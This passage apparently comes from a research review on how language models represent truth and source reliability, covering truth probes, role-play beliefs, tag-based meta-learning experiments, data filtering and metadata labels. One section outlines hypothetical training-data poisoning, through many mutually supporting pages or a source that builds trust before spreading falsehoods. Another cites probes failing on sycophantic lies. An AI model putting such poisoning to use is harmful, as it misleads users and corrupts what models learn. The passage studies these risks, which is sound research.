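Other researchers have searched models for a representation of truth without asking how it got there. They usually train a linear probe on activations from true and false statements. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a "truth direction" along which true statements score higher than false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that such directions work across topics and sentence structures. A truth direction represents a property of statements rather than writers, but a model that couldn't tell true statements from false ones would have little basis for judging a writer's record.

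Critics object that a probe may detect some other property that correlates with truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." By layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect. But when the statements contained "not", probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always called true statements false and false ones true. A probe that detects whether the city and the country belong together would make the same errors, since "Paris is not in France" is false but mentions a matching pair.

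Probes from the middle layers handled negation correctly, so the model does seem to compute something closer to truth after the early layers. For arithmetic and for counting the cities in a list, probes could read truth only from even later layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds that the directions for affirmative statements and for statements in general are more consistent with each other in more capable models. Some of the early failures may therefore reflect weak models or the wrong choice of layer.

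Style is a harder problem. If a model's correct answers tend to be shorter than its wrong ones, for example, a probe can do well just by measuring length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) blocked such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and training the probe to detect whether the added word was right. Within both the correct answers and the wrong ones, each word appeared equally often, so neither the answer's style nor the added word was any help alone.

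They tested three small models and measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5. The balanced probes scored between 0.69 and 0.76 on new questions from the dataset they were trained on, and between 0.57 and 0.74 on two other datasets. Ordinary probes did better on the original dataset for two of the three models but worse in five of the six tests on other datasets, which suggests they relied partly on shortcuts. The balanced probes' scores indicate a real but fairly weak signal. Small non-linear classifiers usually did better than linear ones, so a single direction doesn't capture all of it.

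Larger models have been easier to probe, but their truth directions don't cover every kind of dishonesty. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and facts within fiction. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

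The probes did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this case, because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked truth would have scored well below 0.5, and one that tracked whether the model did what the user expected would have scored well above it. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently.

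A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so at least one direction covers every case. But pushing the model's activations along this general direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth made them better. The model may not use the general direction, even though researchers can read it from the activations. This is a reason for caution about the Llama-3-8B result, in which Ravfogel and colleagues took their direction from the same narrow kind of statement they tested it on.

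Truth is also hard to separate from majority opinion. Writers hardly ever disagree about which country Paris is in, so a probe that detected the most common view would look like one that detected the truth. Telling the two probes apart would require claims that most people believe but experts reject. Joshi and colleagues used such claims when they finetuned Alpaca on TruthfulQA, but Alpaca may simply have learned to say no in that experiment.

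### Keeping a character's beliefs apart from the facts

If models represent truth separately from what a particular writer would say, they should be able to voice a false belief while still representing it as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this by having Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. The paper compared statements the characters would have accepted, such as the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light, with statements they would have rejected. All the statements were false by modern standards.

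After finetuning on 300 answers in character, the model gave the character's identity as its own 98% of the time. Yet the truth probe's scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When the experimenters had the model assert one of these beliefs and then challenged the claim, the model maintained it 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. Often the model retracted the claim while staying in character.

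Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate what a character would accept from what he would reject. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the model appears to represent "Darwin would say this" and "this is true" independently. This fits the results from the arithmetic networks, which encoded both the truthful answer and the untruthful one. But the separation isn't absolute, since a more intensive kind of character training raised the scores for false beliefs by 0.12, and the model then defended those beliefs 62% of the time.

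Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. This matters less for comparing the two sets of statements, since both are false and cover the same topics, but it makes it unclear what the model keeps separate from the character's opinions. The model had also been through post-training, which may have strengthened the separation.

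### Do models represent the reliability of named sources?

The experiments so far concern unnamed writers, invented ones or historical characters. The most direct evidence about real sources comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) made screenshots of news articles in which only the newspaper's name changed, then asked a model whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. Their credibility score, the log odds of "Yes" against "No", ranged from 6.3 for the New York Times to −4.6 for the National Enquirer. Across eight outlets, the ranking correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings, although with so few outlets the true correlation could be much lower.

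Liao and Cao also show that a probe's accuracy can easily mislead. A probe that only had to separate the four reputable outlets from the four disreputable ones was perfect even at the first layer, where it could succeed just by recognizing the names. They therefore trained probes to predict the credibility score itself and tested them on an outlet left out of training. These probes worked best at layer 19. When they copied activations from a screenshot of one outlet into the model's processing of another, the credibility score began to transfer at about the same layer, which is evidence that the model uses this information. In a comparison of seven models, the larger ones generally distinguished more sharply between outlets, and their rankings were closer to the professional one.

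A model could learn these ratings without recognizing truthful writers. Many people know the National Enquirer's reputation without ever having read it, and a model trained on the internet has access to what many of them have written. Joshi and colleagues mention a related possibility, that a model sorts other text using the few statements that fact-checking websites have labeled true or false. Learning from reputation is a good form of vigilance, but it makes a model dependent on whoever wrote about the source. The model that Liao and Cao studied rated the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, the reverse of the professional ranking.

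## Can training teach a model to learn more from reliable sources?

A model that rates the National Enquirer as far less reliable than the New York Times could still absorb both papers' claims equally well in training. The low rating would work like vigilance during learning only if it made the model learn less from the Enquirer's articles. The best evidence that something like this can happen comes from finetuning experiments that Krasheninnikov and colleagues first released in 2023 and published in 2024. They call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary next-token training produces it without being designed to.

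### Aliases and tags

The experiment replaces the names of famous people with aliases, which are random strings such as "xyz". The model reads definitions, which identify the person behind an alias, and question-answer pairs, which give a fact about that person, such as "What did xyz do?" followed by "Queen". Each definition includes one of two tags, random six-character strings that represent two sources. Because the tags have no prior meaning for the model, any difference in how it comes to treat them must result from the finetuning.

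In the first stage, definitions with one tag always fit the answers, and definitions with the other tag never do. Suppose the reliable tag is "qwerty" and the unreliable tag is "asdfgh". If the model trains on "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", all the answers about xyz are true of Cleopatra. If it trains on "asdfgh abc Socrates", the answers about abc are true of someone other than Socrates. Definitions and questions are in separate documents, so the definition of xyz can improve the model's answers only if training has stored the link between xyz and Cleopatra in its parameters.

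In the second stage, the model trains only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show whether the definitions are right. The researchers then ask the model about the new aliases and count an answer as correct if it is true of the person the definition names.

| Stage | Definition | What the training answers show | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | xyz is Cleopatra | A held-out question about xyz |
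| 1 | asdfgh abc Socrates | abc is not Socrates | A held-out question about abc |
| 2 | qwerty bgn Darwin | Nothing | Are answers about bgn true of Darwin? |
| 2 | asdfgh qwe Curie | Nothing | Are answers about qwe true of Curie? |

Nothing in the second stage indicates that either definition, of bgn or of qwe, is more reliable than the other. So if the model treats bgn as Darwin more often than it treats qwe as Curie when answering questions, it must have learned something about the tags in the first stage.

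Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran this experiment on Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters. The data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They used each tag to introduce 1,000 people in the first stage and 320 in the second. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags and aliases.

After the first stage, compared with its results on aliases that had no definition, the model did better on aliases with reliable definitions and slightly worse on aliases with unreliable ones. So it internalized even the unreliable definitions to some extent, although they conflicted with everything else it had read about those aliases. After the second stage, it answered more questions correctly about new aliases with the reliable tag than about those with the unreliable tag. The gap was small but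 statistically clear. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did worse overall, but the gap was proportionally larger.

The model's training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition. It learned to predict "Curie" after "asdfgh qwe" about as well as "Darwin" after "qwerty bgn", but it used the first link less when answering questions. This is the earlier distinction between learning to predict a hoax paper and internalizing its claims. So a training objective that weights every token equally can still produce unequal internalization.

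### What the effect depends on

The gap first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can't detect that an answer conflicts with "abc is Socrates" unless it has learned something about Socrates. The effect also appeared in larger GPT-Neo models, in Llama-2-7B, and with questions about films and books instead of people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as another replication, but the results in their appendix are mixed. When T5-3B was trained on both stages' data at once, the effect was only "seemingly present", and accuracy was falling. With separate stages, the effect appeared to be absent on questions about films and books.

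The effect did not require pretraining. A small transformer trained from scratch on a toy version of the task showed a weak but statistically clear gap over 50 runs. In this version, aliases stood for numbers from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether an alias's number was in a list of eight. When the researchers gave the model more than 12 training questions per alias, it could easily reach 99% accuracy, but the definitions stopped making any difference. The model could apparently work out the numbers from the questions alone, so learning which definitions to use would have helped little. A source cue may therefore matter most for claims that a model has few other ways to learn. An image-recognition network also showed the effect, with a pattern of pixels as the tag, but only when the data contained at least about 50 aliases.

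Word order made a large difference. The effect survived when the standard order of tag, alias, name was changed to alias, tag, name. When the name came before the alias, the model did very poorly on the direct questions and showed no gap between the tags. This fits the "reversal curse", in which models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came last, after the alias and the name, the gap disappeared on the direct questions and was smaller on the ordinary questions.

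That last result makes sense because next-token prediction uses only the preceding text. A tag at the end of a sentence can't affect the model's prediction of an earlier name, so it has little influence on how the model learns that name. Many real source cues come late in a text. The bixonimania papers, for example, thanked the Starship Enterprise in their acknowledgements, after most of the false claims.

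### Two awkward results

In the main experiment, the tags perfectly predicted whether a definition fitted the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested less accurate tags, so that some definitions tagged "reliable" conflicted with the answers and some tagged "unreliable" fitted them. When each tag was right half the time, the model internalized the definitions that fitted the answers, regardless of their tags. As the tags became more accurate, the model internalized definitions tagged "reliable" increasingly more than those tagged "unreliable".

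At 95% reliability, the model internalized the wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than the correct definitions with the unreliable tag. Suppose a usually accurate encyclopedia says that xyz is Cleopatra, but you have read five facts about xyz that fit only Isaac Newton. You would probably conclude that the encyclopedia was wrong. The model tended to follow the encyclopedia, even though the conflicting facts were in its training data.

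The test may exaggerate this. The researchers asked directly for the person's name, and only the definitions put aliases next to names. To answer "Newton", the model would have had to combine several facts from separate documents, which is much harder than recalling one definition. The model may therefore have failed partly because the reasoning was too hard, and not only because it relied too much on the source.

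The other awkward result is that, when asked for names directly, the model did better on aliases with a third tag, which appeared only in the second stage, than on aliases with the reliable tag. A sensible hearer wouldn't learn more from a stranger than from someone who had repeatedly been right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this. When they trained the model on both stages at once, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

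The first stage may have made the model learn less from both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one. For instance, the model might already associate each familiar tag with a thousand other names, which could interfere with learning new ones. If so, it would be misleading to say that the model learned to trust the reliable source. The experiment firmly supports only the claim that the model learned less from the familiar unreliable source than from the familiar reliable one.

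### Gradient alignment

Why would a tag change how much a model learns from a sentence? One explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. If $g_D$ is the gradient for a definition and $\eta$ is the size of the step, the step changes the loss on a related question by approximately

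$$-\eta\, g_D \cdot g_Q = -\eta\, |g_D|\,|g_Q|\cos\phi,$$

where $g_Q$ is the gradient for the question and its answer, and $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are perpendicular, the model learns the definition and its answer stays about the same. With gradients of length 1 and a step size of 0.1, a cosine of 0.3 would lower the loss on the question by 0.03, and a cosine of 0.1 would lower it by only 0.01.

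According to the gradient-alignment hypothesis, the first stage brings the parameters to a point where the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag are closer in direction to those of their questions. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the gradients of the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them. The cosine between definition and question gradients was higher for the reliable tag. The definition gradients were also longer for that tag, which further increases how much training on a definition improves the answer.

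They suggest that the alignment may come from training on small batches. Smith and colleagues argued in 2021 that updating a model on a few examples at a time steers it toward parameters where different batches have similar gradients, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. As the hypothesis predicts, the gap between the tags shrank with larger batches and effectively disappeared when a batch contained nearly all the data. But larger batches also made the model worse at every kind of question, so the gap might have shrunk because the model was learning less overall.

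For a small step, the formula makes a larger product of the two gradients practically equivalent to greater internalization. The gradient measurements therefore show that the difference exists before the second stage begins, so it must lie in the way the model learns, but they don't explain why the first stage created it.

Meta-learning algorithms such as MAML, which Finn and colleagues published in 2017, are designed to produce a similar result by searching for parameters from which further training will generalize well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding is surprising because the model reached such parameters without any search for them, and because internalizing one kind of definition more than the other brought no benefit in the second stage. That stage contained no questions, so a model that internalized both kinds equally would have had the same training loss.

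### Selective retrieval

The other explanation, the selective-retrieval hypothesis, is that the difference arises when the model answers questions. On this account, the model stores definitions with the two tags slightly differently. During the first stage, it learns to retrieve the reliable ones when answering questions, because the others don't help. It then stores new definitions like old ones with the same tag, so it retrieves "bgn is Darwin" more readily than "qwe is Curie".

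If the model used the tag when answering, its activations should contain information about the tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations for questions about first-stage aliases to predict which tag had come with each alias's definition. The probes did no better than guessing with the standard word order, and they also failed to predict whether the alias had been defined at all. They succeeded when the alias came first and the tag second.

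The effect occurs with the standard order, where the probes failed, so the model probably doesn't work by recalling the tag and then deciding whether to use the definition. In a later summary of the work, Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated". In a refined version, the model might always retrieve from where it stores reliable definitions and get only noise for the other aliases, but then a probe should be able to tell noise from a real definition, and it couldn't. However, linear probes can miss information that a model encodes nonlinearly.

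Models can retain some information about how they learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model was finetuned in six stages, its average activations for the material from each stage lay along a straight line in the order of training. The model could also use this information to answer questions about the order. When a model learned something is different from where the information came from, but this result makes it less likely that the probes failed because models retain no information about their training.

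The failed probes suggest a comparison with people, who may discount a claim from a known liar at once and later forget who said it. The discount can still protect them, because they never came to believe the claim. If the gradient explanation is right, the tag similarly affects how much the model internalizes during training, and the model doesn't need to remember it afterwards. Under this explanation, the model would lack a further benefit of human source memory, which lets a person reconsider a claim if she later discovers that the source was lying.

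A third reading is that the model learns what the tags mean, so that one means "is" and the other "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested part of this idea by skipping the first stage and using the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model internalized the "is" statements better when they asked for names directly, but not when they asked about facts such as nationality. They also point out that knowing what a tag means explains how a model would read a sentence, but not why training on the sentence would change its later answers less.

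To learn the meaning of a tag, the model would have to infer from many separate documents that one source was accurate. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, studied a related kind of inference, in which a model explains what it observes using facts from its earlier training. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always answers in German. After seeing German answers presented as its own, GPT-4o was more likely to give its name as Pangolin. It struggled to identify two other chatbots from their behaviour, and the smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three. GPT-4o is much more capable than Pythia and still made such inferences unevenly, so explicit reasoning about sources seems unlikely to explain the results with Pythia.

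### From tags to newspapers

Sentences on the internet don't begin with perfectly informative tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that models might learn to internalize Wikipedia more than the message board 4chan, but their experiments don't test this. Two later lines of work use more realistic cues, and their results differ.

The test is stricter if two sources contradict each other about the same thing. In one design from *Taken out of context* (2023), two sources attribute different behaviour to the same chatbot. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) did something similar with writing styles in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two contradictory sets of biographies for each, so that a newspaper-style text might give one birthplace and a novel-style text another. After finetuning Llama-2-7B on both, they measured how often the model gave a higher probability to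 the newspaper's version. A model with no preference would do so about 50% of the time.

| Styles compared | How often the model preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't merely matching their style. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size among the Pythia models and also appeared in two Chinese models.

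Li and colleagues had not yet taught the model anything about these styles, so the preference presumably came from pretraining. This is the nearest thing to evidence of implicit meta-learning from natural text, but it doesn't show that the model had learned that newspapers are more accurate. The formal biographies may just be easier to learn from, since the model learned facts faster from them even when there were no contradictions. Misspellings such as "hiyer edukashun", for example, break into unusual tokens. The preference also varied greatly by type of fact, with the model favouring the newspaper over the novel 80% of the time for birth dates but only 55% of the time for employers.

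Slocum and colleagues found that the credibility of the people and institutions cited in training documents had almost no effect on how much a model believed the documents' claim. They wrote three versions of a set of documents supporting a single false claim. One version cited well-known, credible people and institutions, one cited plausible fictional ones, and one had no such markers. After finetuning, Llama 3.3 70B believed the claim about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic, and one of the affected tests was full of technical language.

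These results are compatible with the tag experiments. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model two sources with opposite records and a cue that always distinguished them. Slocum and colleagues used up to 40,000 documents that all agreed, and that much repetition may have led the model to internalize the claim regardless of its stated source. A famous name is also a weak cue, because crank websites cite Stanford and Oxford too. Still, a reader would care whether a startling claim came from a real institute or a fictional one. If pretraining had given the model a strong tendency to learn more from reputable sources, the Slocum experiment should have had some chance of revealing it.

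Nobody appears to have published a direct test of implicit meta-learning in natural pretraining as of late 2026. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave it to future work, and Li and colleagues say that a causal experiment would have required too much compute. One could pretrain two models on the same text, except that the second model's copy would have one website's claims altered to conflict with the rest of the data. If both models were then trained on identical new claims from that website, any difference in how well they internalized those claims would be due to the website's record.

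### Useful is not the same as true

An alias has no meaning outside the experiment, so no outside fact makes it true that xyz is Cleopatra. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call a definition reliable if it helps the model predict the answers in its training data. If liars had written all the answers, the reliable tag would have been the one whose definitions matched their false answers.

Information can also help a model predict ordinary text without being true, or be true without helping. Knowing the plot of a famous novel helps a model predict thousands of reviews and essays, although none of the events happened, while an accurate parish record that nobody else mentions helps it predict almost nothing. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) removed truth as a factor by training models on biographies of invented people. They counted a text as useful if its facts came up often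 enough in training. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models stored about a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Adding a special token to the start of every useful text raised this to about half. The models had learned to prioritize whatever followed the token, which indicated only that the facts were repeated often.

Li and colleagues show that agreement from other texts can make a source more influential. They attributed contradictory biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added unattributed biographies that agreed with the first group nine times as often as with the second. The model then tended to prefer the first group's claims about other people, who had no additional biographies. When support was evenly split, it had almost no preference. With the same method, evenly split support removed the model's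 preference for newspapers over novels, and a nine-to-one majority for the novels reversed it.

This is a sensible way to learn about sources if their errors are independent, but not if they copy one another, like the ten people who all heard about the brilliant doctor from the same friend. If a rumour has spread to 500 pages, an accurate correction appears on only 20, and knowing what a page will say saves the model 2 bits each time, then learning the rumour saves 1,000 bits and learning the correction saves 40. Any style or phrase that the 500 pages share could then become a cue to learn more from similar pages.

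Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could "easily" poison a model in this way, whether or not anyone intends it. An attacker could either publish many pages that support one another or build a good record and then use it to spread falsehoods. The result at 95% reliability suggests that the second approach might work, because the model internalized a trusted source's occasional falsehoods more than a distrusted source's occasional truths. Both attacks are still hypothetical for natural pretraining, where the effect itself is unproven.

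Copied pages share wording and mistakes, so a model could in principle learn to recognize that 500 pages have a single origin. But the training objective rewards it for using those similarities to predict the next copy, not for treating the 500 pages as one piece of evidence.

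## What changes when developers filter or label the sources?

Developers can delete most copies of a widely repeated rumour before training starts. They also discard pages they consider poor, repeat pages they consider good, and sometimes begin each page with a label showing its source. These choices make training treat sources differently, even though the loss function does not. But they protect a model from false claims only to the extent that they track reliability, and developers mostly select for qualities other than reliability.

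### How developers choose web pages

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection selected the training text for Beam, a large language model that anyone can download. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages, removed exact copies, and set aside pages about mathematics, code and science for separate treatment. The table shows what happened to the remaining English text.

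| Stage | Tokens left (trillions) |
|---|---|
| After removing exact copies | 100.8 |
| After removing near-copies | 47.0 |
| After applying simple rules | 14.9 |
| After applying a quality classifier | 6.7 |

Only about one token in fifteen remained after filtering. Removing near-copies cut more than half of the text, which should reduce how often a rumour appears when websites copy it from one another. It wouldn't help much if 500 people each put the rumour in their own words.

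The simple rules use signals such as the length of a page or how often it repeats phrases. Reflection computed about forty of these signals for each page, and none of them checks whether a claim is true. Only one, which looks up the web address in a blocklist, depends on who published the page.

For the last stage, Reflection had a language model judge whether several hundred thousand pages were worth keeping, then trained a small classifier to imitate its judgements. The classifier sorted the text into twenty quality tiers. Reflection kept the top nine and repeated the best pages up to about twice. *Olmo 3* (2025) discarded the worst 40% of text on each topic and repeated the best up to seven times. Repetition weights sources directly, because a page that appears seven times in training contributes seven times to the loss.

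Reflection compared classifiers mainly by training models on the pages each one selected and measuring how well those models predicted other text. The developers were therefore judging data by largely the same standard used to train the models, which is how well they predict text. A classifier could do well on this test by selecting accurate pages or by selecting pages that resemble the test text.

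### What filtering does to an answer

Suppose a developer keeps only the formal documents in the earlier drug example. Out of every 100 documents, that leaves 54 reliable and 8 unreliable ones, and the probability of "safe" when there is no clue about the source rises from 0.61 to 0.84.

A model trained on the unfiltered text could also reach 0.84, but only when the preceding text was formal. Filtering makes 0.84 the default, which matters because most people who ask about the drug won't write like a health agency. This is probably the main way filtering makes a model more accurate, and it doesn't require the model to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

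Filtering by style, like judging by style, can't separate reliable writers from unreliable ones if both write equally formally. The filter also removes the most obvious examples of bad sources, so the model has fewer chances to learn what they look like.

Filters can also remove good sources. Reflection found that a standard set of rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the web text on mathematics, code and science that it eventually kept. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a similar problem with classifiers meant to select factual documents. When the developers searched for useful factual pages, 35% of those they found had passed the filters, while another 24% were in their raw collection but had been filtered out.

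### Do quality classifiers measure accuracy?

FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier, predicts how a language model would rate a page's educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether it and two similar classifiers respond to style. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. All three classifiers gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average, and FineWeb-Edu's mean rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages rose from 2 or less to at least 3, the usual cutoff.

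Some of that increase may be justified, since readers can learn the same facts better from a well-organized page. But the rewriting added no new evidence and corrected no errors, except by accident. Part of the problem may also come from the language models whose ratings were used to train the classifiers. On 100 pages, mostly ones whose scores had changed a lot, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than a language model did.

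The reverse experiment would test accuracy more directly. A researcher could replace the correct dates, doses and names in good pages with wrong ones and change nothing else. If the scores stayed the same, the classifier would be measuring style or educational value regardless of truth. The FineWeb-Edu classifier would probably do poorly, because it has only 110 million parameters and can process only 512 tokens at once. In a hoax like the bixonimania papers, the admission that everything is made up could easily come after the first 512 tokens.

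Some developers consider accuracy when they rate pages. For *Gaperon* (2025), a set of English and French models, the developers wrote a rating prompt whose criteria included "factual reliability and use of credible sources". But each page received a single quality score that also covered clarity, and a smaller classifier then learned to predict that score, so a clear but false page could still score well. A rater that sees only the page can catch an error only if the error conflicts with the rater's prior knowledge or with something else on the page. People check a stranger's remark in the same way, and the method works badly on unfamiliar subjects.

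### Putting the web address first

Developers can label sources instead of discarding them. One method, metadata conditioning, places information about a document, such as its web address, before the document's text during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) motivates the method by comparing it to how people adjust their understanding of a text according to its source. For example, the web contains both biographies of Apple's Tim Cook and jokes that he "doesn't cook anymore", and a page's address helps distinguish them.

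For the first 90% of training, Gao and colleagues put the site's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document. The model could use the name to predict the document, but they didn't train it to predict the name. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would learn to work without them. They needed this last phase because a model that saw site names throughout training averaged only 50.3% on ten standard tests when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining.

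A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% with both phases. The model trained with site names reached that score after 160 billion tokens, a third fewer than the 240 billion used in ordinary pretraining. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but repeating the end of an ordinary run with different data changed the average by just 0.1 points or so.

One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If the model had learned to rely on accurate sites, we would expect a clear improvement on this test.

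| Model size (parameters) | Average of ten tests: ordinary → with site names | TruthfulQA: ordinary → with site names |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 51.5% → 51.7% | 39.2% → 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion | 55.7% → 56.7% | 35.2% → 38.5% |
| 3 billion | 59.2% → 59.8% | 38.1% → 36.4% |
| 8 billion | 57.8% → 58.4% | 35.2% → 35.0% |

The average score rose at every model size, but the TruthfulQA score rose only at 1.6 billion parameters. The model of that size also improved on TruthfulQA when Gao and colleagues used two other collections of web text, so the gain may be real. But a higher TruthfulQA score doesn't always indicate a better model. The model that saw site names throughout training had the best TruthfulQA score, 41.0%, but the worst average.

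Site names can also affect a model's answers after training. When the researchers put the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, before questions from a test of common sense, the model got 60.9% right, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. The model may have learned that trivia sites are more accurate, or just that they contain more questions followed by short answers. Comparing two quiz sites with the same format but different error rates would distinguish between these explanations.

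On TruthfulQA, Gao and colleagues tried an invented address, factcheckfun.com. It raised the score of the model trained with site names by 1.6 points and that of the model trained without them by 1.9. Recognizing the words "fact check" was apparently enough to improve the score, and a model can learn those words from ordinary text.

### Is it the source that helps?

Gao and colleagues also replaced each site name with a random string, so every Wikipedia page, for example, had the same meaningless code. The average score was again 56.7%, so the result didn't depend on names that indicated a site's reputation. The model could still have learned from the pages that one code marked a better source than another, as models did with random tags in the finetuning experiments.

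Short descriptions of each page's topic and type, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well as site names, averaging 56.6%. These descriptions reveal little about whether a page is accurate, so this result is stronger evidence against reliability as the explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest that labels may let a model prioritize useful groups of documents, or may only help it organize what it learns, without ranking the groups by quality.

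*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several ways of labeling the training text for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the labels were full web addresses, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test results that ordinary pretraining reached with 100 billion. Labels for educational quality, or for topic and format, made no noticeable difference. The researchers also failed to reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' two-phase method, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

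The earlier finding that only addresses help was mostly due to how little detail the other labels gave, so it is weak evidence that models benefit from knowing the source and not the subject. The text had already passed a quality filter, so the quality label had only three possible values, while full addresses usually differ from page to page. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), used quality scores with about ten times as many levels. With these scores, models trained on 60 billion tokens matched models trained on 100 billion without them, the same gain as with addresses. More detailed topic labels also helped, though less.

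The follow-up also tested parts of the address separately. The average score rose from 46.7% to 47.2% with the site name alone, to 46.9% with only the rest of the address, and to 47.7% with the full address. The rest of an address often summarizes the page, as in "/wiki/Metadata", so some of the benefit of full addresses comes from indicating the subject. The site name seems to help on its own, but it can indicate a style or a type of page as well as a publisher.

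The researchers also trained small non-linear classifiers on the models' activations. These classifiers were better at identifying which of 13 Guardian journalists had written an article, and at predicting a page's educational quality score, when the models had been trained on addresses. So addresses helped the models represent authorship and educational quality, but neither is the same as reliability, and the researchers didn't test whether the models could distinguish accurate writers from inaccurate ones.

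### When labels make a model worse at inferring the source

A model that always sees the source has less need to infer it from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They built 32 grammars by making five choices, each between two sets of rules, and trained small transformers on sentences from all of them. Half of the training sentences had labels that revealed some or all of the choices. The researchers then gave the transformers the start of a sentence, without labels, and measured how often the completions were grammatical.

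| Choices revealed by the labels | After 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Given only five tokens, the networks trained with detailed labels nearly always failed. Probes trained to identify the grammar from these networks' activations also did little better than chance. Given 25 tokens, the same networks did as well as the network trained without labels, or better.

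The mixture formula from earlier suggests why. A prediction depends on how probable each source is given the text so far, and on what each source would write next. Labels make it easier to learn what each source would write. But when a label is present, the model doesn't have to infer the source from the text, so it gets less practice at doing so.

This explanation may be incomplete. A network that can't infer the grammar after five tokens should also be worse at predicting the next token, yet the loss at that point was 0.8867 without labels and 0.8866 with all five. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that the advantage in one part of the formula offsets the disadvantage in the other, but such an exact cancellation would be surprising.

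The result is at least compatible with the findings on real text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the URLs raised scores from 46.7% to 47.8% when each question followed five solved examples, but barely raised them when the question stood alone. However, they did no clear harm on short prompts, so the collapse seen with artificial grammars may not occur with real text.

Labels may help least when a model most needs to judge a source for itself, such as when a user pastes in a paragraph without its address or asks a one-line question that gives no hint of whose answer she wants. This risk matters in practice because developers already use labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put the content type, language, subject area and source before each training text. However, the grammar study can't show whether labels affect judgements of reliability, because none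 of its grammars is more truthful than another.

### Marking the useful text

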